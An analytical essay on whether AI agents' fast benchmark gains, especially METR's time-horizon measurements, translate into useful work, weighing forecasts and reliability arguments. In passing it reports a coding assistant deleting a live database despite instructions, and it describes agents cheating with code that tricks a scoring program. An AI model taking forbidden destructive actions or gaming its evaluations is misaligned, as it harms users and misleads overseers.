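Cotra has published enough precise forecasts for readers to check her record. On January 14, 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she predicted a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record was then just under five hours. The next month METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and on March 5 Cotra wrote that her software forecasts "already feel much too conservative". She now guessed that the figure would be more than 100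 hours by the end of the year.

METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the forecast she abandoned than to the one that replaced it. The comparison is rough because METR has since added longer and harder tasks, and its estimate for Opus 4.6 had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Still, she seems to have overcorrected. Greenblatt's August 2025 forecast was too low. He expected two-week horizons around the start of 2028, which at his assumed rate implies about 15 hours in November 2026.

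In January, Cotra also chose ten tasks, five that she thought agents had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year and five that she thought had about a 20% chance. She assessed them in mid-August in *hurtling through 2026*.

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Task with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
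| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a longer film of festival quality: not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: mathematics done, writing in doubt |

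Cotra concluded that agents were reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. They were furthest ahead in mathematics, and three weeks later OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof. Planning a party looks much easier, but she could find no clear example of an agent doing the whole job. She wrote that every component seemed to be in place. She attributed the shortfall in wedding planning to weaknesses in reliability and judgement. Her list may make agents look better than they are, because she picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

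The forecasts for 2025 erred in a more surprising way, by overestimating benchmark progress and underestimating revenue. Cotra was too optimistic about almost every benchmark, but her revenue forecast was badly low. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $17 billion or so a year by December 2025, and the reported figure was $30.5 billion, although a starting figure that was too low may explain part of the error. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best model reached 74.5%. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

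Scores have fallen short of the forecasts while revenue has exceeded them. This is some of the better evidence for the optimists, since a widening gap would be expected to produce the reverse. But revenue measures what customers pay rather than what they gain, and much of it comes from ordinary chatbots. It is also well behind the $100 billion a year that Aschenbrenner sketched, according to *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026). The scorecard leaves his main prediction for 2027 open because agents are strong at coding but have not been shown to do research from start to finish on their own.

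The AI Futures Project judged in February 2026 that overall measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and in August that it was running at 70 to 90%. FutureSearch, a rival group that had expected slower progress, wrote a year after the scenario was published that many of its predictions "seem scarily close to our reality". The AI Futures Project pushed its own dates back during 2025, then brought them forward again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

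The largest revision came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up of this size less than a 4% chance. They now think AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers sometime in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development. That is a lot to base mainly on one assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

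### What has to be true at each step

For gains on tests to lead to useful work, progress on tasks that a program can check has to carry over to tasks that no program can check. METR's November results are discouraging here. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, although the same models were still improving quickly at coding. Agents also need the unwritten knowledge that employees pick up over months, so either someone has to give it to them or they need a way to acquire it themselves.

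Clients accept an agent's work only if the agent shares their standard for finished work. Otherwise the agent stops when the work passes its own checks, and a person has to find the remaining faults. Agents now meet a professional standard on a growing share of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, though still on fewer than half.

The assumption about output is the most demanding. Narayanan's limit of 1.5 times for a software team applies if agents only write code. If they also halved the time spent on deciding what to build and delivering it, the limit would rise to three times. To go much further, agents would have to take over nearly all of that work too, including decisions for which a person is now responsible. A drop-in worker might be able to make those decisions, but its employer would still have to let it. Aschenbrenner expected that regulation and social choices could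 slow this in medicine and law.

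## The case that the gap will persist

Most people who expect the gap to last agree that models are improving quickly. Some think agents fail too unpredictably to do high-stakes work unsupervised. Others think agents can't get better at a job by doing it, or that companies and laws will change slowly however good the agents become. The main proponents expect the gap to last for years or decades, but none of them thinks it is permanent.

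### Reliability lags behind capability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, part of a Princeton University team that studies how to test agents, borrow their argument from safety engineering, where nobody would certify an aircraft because it flies correctly on average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. An inconsistent agent might approve the same refund request on three attempts out of five. An agent that lacks robustness might book the right flight for a user who writes "Friday morning" and the wrong one for a user who writes "Friday AM". An unpredictable agent might report 90% confidence in answers that are right 55% of the time. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, concerns how much damage a failure does. For example, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database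 despite instructions not to.

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent saves money, because that also depends on how much each mistake costs. Suppose an agent handles refund requests, saving the company $5 each time it gets one right and costing $100 each time it gets one wrong. At 90% accuracy, 1,000 requests save $4,500 and cost $10,000, so the company loses money. At 99%, the same requests save $4,950 and cost $1,000. But if each mistake costs $1,000, perhaps because customers sue, the company loses money even at 99% and needs just over 99.5% to break even.

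If a mistake would do ten times as much damage, the success rate therefore needs roughly another nine, such as going from 90% to 99%. In an October 2025 interview, Andrej Karpathy said that each nine takes the same amount of work, and that he saw two or three nines added in about five years at Tesla. If that holds for agents, one that succeeds 90% of the time in a demonstration may still be years away from working unattended in a job where mistakes do a lot of damage.

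Predictable failures take less work to handle. If a refund agent processing 1,000 requests fails only on the 100 in foreign currencies, staff can take those over. If the 100 failures could be anywhere, staff have to check all 1,000 requests to find them. Narayanan makes the same point with an example of an agent that is 70% accurate.

Retrying can fix a random failure, but only if the failure is detected. Tests can detect failures in programming or mathematics, whereas a wrong refund may go unnoticed until the customer complains. The argument that unreliability will keep the gap open is strongest for work where mistakes are both serious and hard to detect.

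It also applies mainly to agents that work alone. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can put up with a bad one, which is how coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan turned this into a rule of thumb that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without people.

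He also pointed out that people in many occupations use AI much less than they could. One explanation is that people adopt new technology slowly. Another is that the people who tried AI learned something about its limits that the industry doesn't know. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Their own tests of 15 models support that concern. Over about two years, accuracy improved a lot, but reliability improved only slightly.

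Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with 100% accuracy would also be reliable, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. But they say that current models are far from 100% on realistic tasks, and they expect this to stay true because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

That answer works better for researchers than for employers. A company's refund requests don't get harder when someone publishes a new benchmark. Once an agent gets 99% of them right, it has little room left to be inconsistent. But a rare, very expensive failure could still keep the company from using it, and an average can't rule out such failures. For each kind of work, people have to measure whether better models make them rare enough.

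Data from inside AI companies suggest that the problem extends beyond customer service. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. The benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models could complete with 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived those estimates from a general index of benchmark scores rather than direct tests of the same models, so part of the difference may come from his method.

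### Agents don't learn a job by doing it

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) bases his argument partly on his own attempts to hand work over to language models. By June 2025 he had spent over 100 hours trying to get them to tidy up transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. He rated the models "5/10" at these short, self-contained, text-only tasks, and he still hired people.

In his view, people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence. He compares using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

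Developers usually set a model's internal numbers during training and keep them fixed while customers use it. Whatever the model picks up about a user during a session exists only as text in its context window. Patel found that a model could become quite useful partway through writing an essay, after he had replaced several of its bad paragraphs with his own, but the next session started from nothing. Summaries help, but he found that Claude Code would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the summary didn't include the reason for it.

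This could outweigh a model's better start. Suppose a new video editor's first episode takes a producer two hours to correct, and each later episode takes 10% less time than the last. Every episode an agent edits takes one hour to correct. From the eighth episode on, the person's work takes less time to correct than the agent's, and by the 17th, the person has taken up less of the producer's time in total. Over 100 episodes, the producer spends about 20 hours correcting the person's work and 100 correcting the agent's.

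The agent's hour won't stay fixed, because better models come out every few months. But a new model, though better at editing in general, still has to learn what this producer likes.

AI companies could try to train models in every skill beforehand. Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI Progress (Dec 2025)* that their efforts to do so were a reason for doubt. The companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If models would soon learn on the job, he wrote, this training was pointless, and if they wouldn't, human-level AI was not close. This argument is a little too simple, since a company might reasonably train a model to use Excel today even if it expected the model to teach itself in two years.

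Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), gives a more general reason why preparation might not be enough. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Sutton also thinks one of the main obstacles to this, neural networks' tendency to lose old skills while learning new ones, is "totally curable". He has a stake in the idea, having co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. His view supports only half of Patel's case, because it suggests that learning on the job is necessary but may not be very hard to achieve.

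Several people in AI think the problem is smaller than Patel made it. Some of their replies concern how much a model could do with better notes:

- Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, treats the matter as one of systems, not learning. A model with every past article, its topic and its readership figures could adapt to a writer without any change to its internal numbers. The newsletter expected this to feel like rapid adaptation by about 2027.
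- Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on Patel's essay, guessed that ordinary extra training would solve the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet made this easy for users. He also thought that most useful work had other obstacles. In mid-2025, agents could not match a programmer who had three hours, and failing to learn was not usually the reason.

Greenblatt also rejected the saxophone comparison. He suggested that people learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he considers these differences of degree, and both were shrinking. Companies can also make up for slow learning by running many copies of a model. What one copy learns can go into every other copy, whereas a person who learns an employer's preferences can't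 pass them on so easily.

People at AI companies were even more confident. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder, sided with Patel.

Patel now expects faster progress, though he hasn't changed his mind about current models. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 13, 2026), he expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. That would include learning on the job, at least two years sooner than in his earlier forecast.

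Patel has not concluded that today's agents can do without such learning. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". AI's progress in mathematics changed his forecast. Like mathematics, AI research has many results that a computer can measure, such as how well a model predicts text outside its training data. He therefore expects AI to become very good at AI research while it is still poor at most jobs. AI could then advance as much in one year as it did from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and the models at the end of that year would be able to learn as people do.

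A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that choosing the right thing to measure is most of the work. Patel answered that good measures already exist, including how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. If he is right, the gap between test scores and useful work will stay wide for the agents companies use now, and later models will close it suddenly. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected something similar of his drop-in remote worker, although Patel started from the opposite side of the argument.

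Researchers disagree about how likely such a leap is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### The limits lie outside the agent

Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader argument that would hold even if agents were reliable and could learn. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took a long time to transform the economy. Narayanan told O'Reilly that the speed at which a technology improves and the speed at which people adopt it follow different rules. Adoption depends on how fast people change their habits and companies find new ways to do business. In a presentation, Narayanan said AI's transformative effects will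 unfold "over decades."

In his keynote he divided the process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, and some people start using the products. In the last and slowest stage, adaptation, organisations rearrange themselves around the technology. He thinks this stage has barely begun even in software engineering, where coding agents spread early.

Narayanan's main example is the electric factory. Factories used to have one huge steam engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners tried replacing the steam engine with an electric generator, and it didn't work. Electricity became useful once they realized they could send power wherever they needed it and arrange the building around an assembly line. This took 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of hiring and training workers. Narayanan compares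 the failed replacement to the idea of AI as a drop-in worker.

Several of the barriers he lists for AI have little to do with a model's ability. Companies have to connect agents to their existing systems. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals know a lot that nobody has made available to a model. Regulations forbid some productive uses, often for good reasons. New medical treatments need clinical trials that can involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, and a more capable model doesn't make patients respond to a drug sooner.

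Narayanan and Patel disagree about whether the main obstacle to AI transforming the economy lies in the models or outside them. Narayanan thinks that AI able to transform the economy already exists. If models stopped improving tomorrow, he would still expect the transformation to happen over a couple of decades as people removed the barriers. Patel wrote in 2025 that the largest companies were held back by what the models couldn't do, not by stodgy management. If progress stopped, he expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear. Evidence for one argument can therefore count against the other. For example, if a company reorganised completely around today's agents and still got little from them, that would support Patel's view.

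### When one step holds back the rest

In economists' "weak link" models, each step of a process depends on the others, so the slowest step limits total output. Suppose agents speed up a share *a* of a process by a factor *s*, and the remaining share takes as long as before. The process then runs 1/((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*) times as fast. If agents make 60% of the process instantaneous, *a*/*s* falls to zero and the process runs 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as fast. Better agents can then speed it up further only by taking over more of the process.

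Suppose an insurer has ten employees who each work 40 hours a week. Each claim takes them ten hours, with six spent collecting documents and writing an assessment and four spent interviewing the claimant and approving the payment, so they handle 40 claims a week. If agents did the first six hours of work instantly, each claim would take only four hours of employees' time, and the same employees could handle 100 a week.

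The gain of 2.5 times assumes every employee can do every part of the job. If six employees only prepare files and the other four only interview and approve, the four can still handle just 40 claims a week. Output doesn't rise until the insurer retrains the six or hires more people to approve claims. The gain therefore depends on the kind of reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow.

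The next table gives the speed of the whole process, compared with its original speed, for different assumptions about the agents.

| Share of the work that agents take over | Agents twice as fast | Agents ten times as fast | Agents instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

Once agents are fast, extending them to more of the process helps much more than making them faster still. Optimists reply that the limit of 2.5 is real but temporary, because agents will move on to the interviews and approvals. In a June 2026 clip that AI Boom Archive (2026) reposted, Amodei said that automating 90% of a job makes people ten times more productive in the other 10%, but that "eventually it gets close to 100%".

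Whether they do depends on why a person still performs those steps. If agents interview claimants badly, a better model may solve the problem. But if the law requires a person to approve the payment, or the insurer wants someone it can hold responsible, the limit would remain even if an agent were excellent at approving claims. The remaining work can also grow, as Narayanan thinks is happening in software engineering. If checking the agents' assessments added one hour to each of the insurer's claims, the maximum gain would fall from 2.5 times to two.

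### How strong the comparison with electricity is

The strongest evidence against the normal-technology view comes from AI companies. After METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But an AI company is about the easiest place for agents to be useful. It has advantages that hospitals lack: it builds the agents, its staff want to use them, much of its work happens on computers, and few regulators have to approve its experiments.

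Organisations should adapt to agents faster than factories adapted to electricity because agents, unlike generators, can help with the reorganisation. They can draft new procedures, connect old software and help train staff. New companies can also start with agents and have nothing to reorganise. However, agents can't shorten clinical trials by much or change laws.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is hard to test against news about models. Many people warmed to it because GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these readers might not have understood it, since one product should not change anyone's view of the long run. For the same reason, a very impressive model doesn't refute it. They acknowledge that opposing worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. A better test would be whether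 organisations change and output rises much faster than with earlier technologies.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts most of their premises. It agrees that benchmarks can misrepresent usefulness, that reliability lags behind capability and that organisations adopt technology slowly, especially where safety is at stake. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to make AI's eventual impact look smaller than it will be. Because this objection is about the size of the eventual impact, it leaves the case for a gap in the next few years mostly intact.

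Narayanan and Kapoor, unlike Patel, have kept to their position in 2026. They published *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* in June and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* in August. In the July keynote, Narayanan allowed that a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, could make the future unlike the past. He takes the possibility seriously but doubts that it would remove the barriers outside the lab. After that talk, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and METR published its report on Anthropic in November. Both make such a discontinuity look more likely, though neither concerns the barriers he emphasises.

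### The factual questions

The two cases lead to different expectations about six things that people can measure:

1. How long a task can agents complete in real workplaces, and does that length grow as quickly as it does on benchmarks?
2. Do errors accumulate over long tasks, or do agents notice and repair them?
3. Would a client accept an agent's work without changes, even when no program can check it?
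4. How much of a person's time does it take to check the work, compared with doing it?
5. Can agents learn a particular employer's job, and use judgment where the instructions run out?
6. Do completed tasks add up to more output for companies and whole economies, or does the work pile up at the steps that people still do?

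## How long a task agents can complete

The longest time horizon among public models rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. People who have reanalysed the data mostly confirm the fast growth but are less confident in the number of hours. The hours also measure how long a task takes someone new to the project, and an employee who already knows the code would probably need far fewer.

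### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method with 170 tasks. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a script. One of the longer ones, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast, takes about eight hours. The method has four steps:

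1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks while it times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours.
2. An agent attempts each task several times, currently six. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for cheating, such as code that tricks the scoring program.
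3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the success rates, plotted against the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from ten to twenty.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve gives the agent's chance of success as

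*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) rearranges this to give the horizon for any success rate *p* as *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*). At 50% this is *h*, and at 80% it is *h*(1/4)^(1/*β*).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and *β* is 1. Its 80% horizon is then 30 minutes. It has a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a more than 99% chance of completing a one-minute task.

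Only two numbers determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon can be misleading. Suppose a newer model does better than an older one on long tasks and equally well on short ones. The best fit may be a flatter curve, with *h* at four hours and *β* at 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. The newer model would then appear less reliable on short tasks than the older one, even though it isn't.

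An agent with a 50% success rate may fail the same tasks every time, or it may fail at random. Narayanan found that this distinction was missing from benchmarks. METR's results and FAQ page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, draws the distinction for GPT-5, whose horizon METR first put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore help mainly with the last group.

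### What a 27-hour horizon means

The hours in a 27-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, not how long an agent can work alone. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look up less. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a 27-hour task in about five and a half hours. An agent can also run for days on a task that would take a person an afternoon, so a long run isn't evidence of a long horizon.

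METR also doesn't count many small tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Because METR leaves out work that is easy to split up, a time horizon doesn't limit the bundled projects that Cotra described.

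An agent with a 27-hour horizon can complete some longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is compatible with a 27-hour horizon, because a model with that horizon has about a 40% chance of completing a 40-hour task if *β* is 1.

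### From one hour to 27

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. From then until early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a margin of error from 166 to 240 days. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, used these results to explain why models scored so well on tests but helped so little with people's daily work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, could complete some tasks that take experts hours, but it was reliable only on tasks that take them up to a few minutes.

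METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The first four rows of the table below come from that release, and the last is the estimate Cotra quoted in March.

| Model | First measured | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
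| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR calculates these intervals by refitting the curve to thousands of random samples of its tasks and runs. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which affected the January figures.

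The intervals are wider for the later models because METR was running out of tasks that those models could fail. When a model completes almost everything, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of hard tasks. When METR added the model Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. With the larger collection, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues had already found a large difference on another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where horizons doubled in about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspected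 that the benchmark's time estimates were too low for its easier tasks.

The agreement between METR's two collections is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that they share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent test of the first.

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published the update that gave the 27-hour figure, using new tasks much longer than the old ones. Horizons had grown about 27-fold in 20 months, which works out to doubling every 4.2 months. METR's fitted trend gives a slightly shorter doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. In January, METR had put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days with its original tasks and 89 days with the larger collection. Progress has stayed much faster than before 2024, but these figures don't show it speeding up further.

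In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that horizons would reach a working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the pace METR measured in November, horizons would reach that length around September 2027. Even if doubling slowed to every seven months again, they would reach it around mid-2028, at the early end of the 2025 range.

### Horizons at 80% and above

The 80% horizon is the relevant measure for an employer who wants the work done four times out of five. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, although both doubled at nearly the same rate. GPT-5 fitted this pattern, with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes when METR first measured it, up from a previous record of 20 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). If the ratio still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of between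 four and a half and seven hours.

Ramez Naam's extrapolation from benchmark scores gave a much higher figure, 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best model in September.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes the data with a different statistical model and concludes that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. It attributes this to METR not modeling how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. By that estimate, the 80% horizon of today's best models would be around half an hour. But METR's curve is fitted to all the tasks, easy and hard, so it should already reflect the average success rate at each length. If the 80% figures are that far off, the shape of the curve is a more likely cause.

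METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. If *β* is 1, under the formula, the 99% horizon would be 1/99 of the 50% horizon, or about 16 minutes for a 27-hour model, but METR has too few tasks to test this. It would need hundreds of varied tasks at each length, and almost none could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their instructions, even a perfect model would score only 98%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends are so alike, but it can't measure them at the rates needed for work like the refund requests discussed earlier.

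### Errors in the human times

METR calculates a task's length only from the times of people who completed it. In the original study, 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Suppose three people try a task, one finishes in four hours, and the other two give up after eight. METR would record four hours, although a typical professional would seem to need more than eight. METR left out the failures because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length.

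ErnestScribbler included the failed attempts and found that models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The same correction would raise a 27-hour horizon to between 35 and 40 hours. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% throughout. If every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same.

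An error that grows with task length would change the trend, and the data on long tasks are weak. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in its January collection and used estimates for the rest. Faisal reports that most human times in the November collection are also estimates. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, since having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

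If the estimates for the longest tasks were twice as long as they should be, the true horizon would be 13.5 hours instead of 27, and horizons would have doubled every 5.3 months since March 2025 instead of every 4.2. That is still faster than the old trend of doubling every seven months.

The error could also go the other way. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not check this and asked METR for the data.

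Some earlier comparisons between models also depended on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, which included the horizons of most leading models in 2025. Six took two to four hours, and most of those came from cybersecurity contests. A developer could have lengthened its model's measured horizon by training it on such contests, even if the model improved little at other work. The January expansion reduced this problem, which is probably worst for the longest tasks, because they are the scarcest.

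### Whether every doubling is equally hard

METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian dropped this assumption and let the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks determine the relationship. They found that difficulty hardly rose among tasks that take a human between 2 and 30 minutes. Their curves also predicted results better than METR's when they tested both on data kept out of the fitting.

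Part of the growth in 2023 and 2024 was therefore easier to achieve than it looked. In METR's January estimates, early versions of GPT-4 had horizons of about three and a half minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour, so models crossed almost all of this flat stretch in those two years, and later growth has been beyond it. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and they found that human time is a good guide to difficulty overall.

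Future horizons are much less certain. In the same reanalysis that questioned the 80% horizons, four growth curves fitted the existing data equally well, but their forecasts differed by years. A steady exponential predicted a 125-year horizon between June 2031 and October 2033, while an accelerating curve predicted one between July 2028 and March 2032. METR prefers the exponential because it fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR has also found no evidence of a slowdown. Neither finding rules out an acceleration gentler than a hyperbola's.

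In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection, which applies to every measure of AI progress. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. No AI benchmark has a unit like that, so a score can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. A time horizon seems to have such a unit because it is measured in hours, but going from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller gain in ability than going from ten to twenty. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is a clear example. The doubling of AI's time horizon every 3.6 months therefore doesn't show that its ability doubles at the same rate.

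METR claims less than this. METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of human labour that a model can replace, and warns that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. An employer can use an estimate of labour without defining ability, but doubling the horizon doesn't make an agent twice as useful. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, which may take people longer to fix.

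### Tidy tasks and experienced employees

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic, yet people share the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR's own ratings support the claim that the tasks are unrealistic. METR checks each task for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a situation that changes while the agent works. The average task has 3.2 of the 16, and none has more than eight, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

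METR can't easily avoid this, because it needs tasks that a program can score. AI companies can train their models on any task of that kind, so METR's tests resemble the work that companies can most easily train their models to do better.

Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is METR's best answer to the criticism that its tasks are too tidy, since it suggests that tidy tasks overstate AI ability but not how fast it is growing. However, the test covered models only up to early 2025, and even the messier tasks were fairly tidy, with none scoring above eight out of 16 for messiness.

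A second experiment used real repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. The sample was small, but the result greatly affects how an employer should interpret a horizon. If the same ratio applied to a 27-hour task, someone who already knew the code could do it in about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. METR therefore recommends comparing agents with a new hire or a freelancer.

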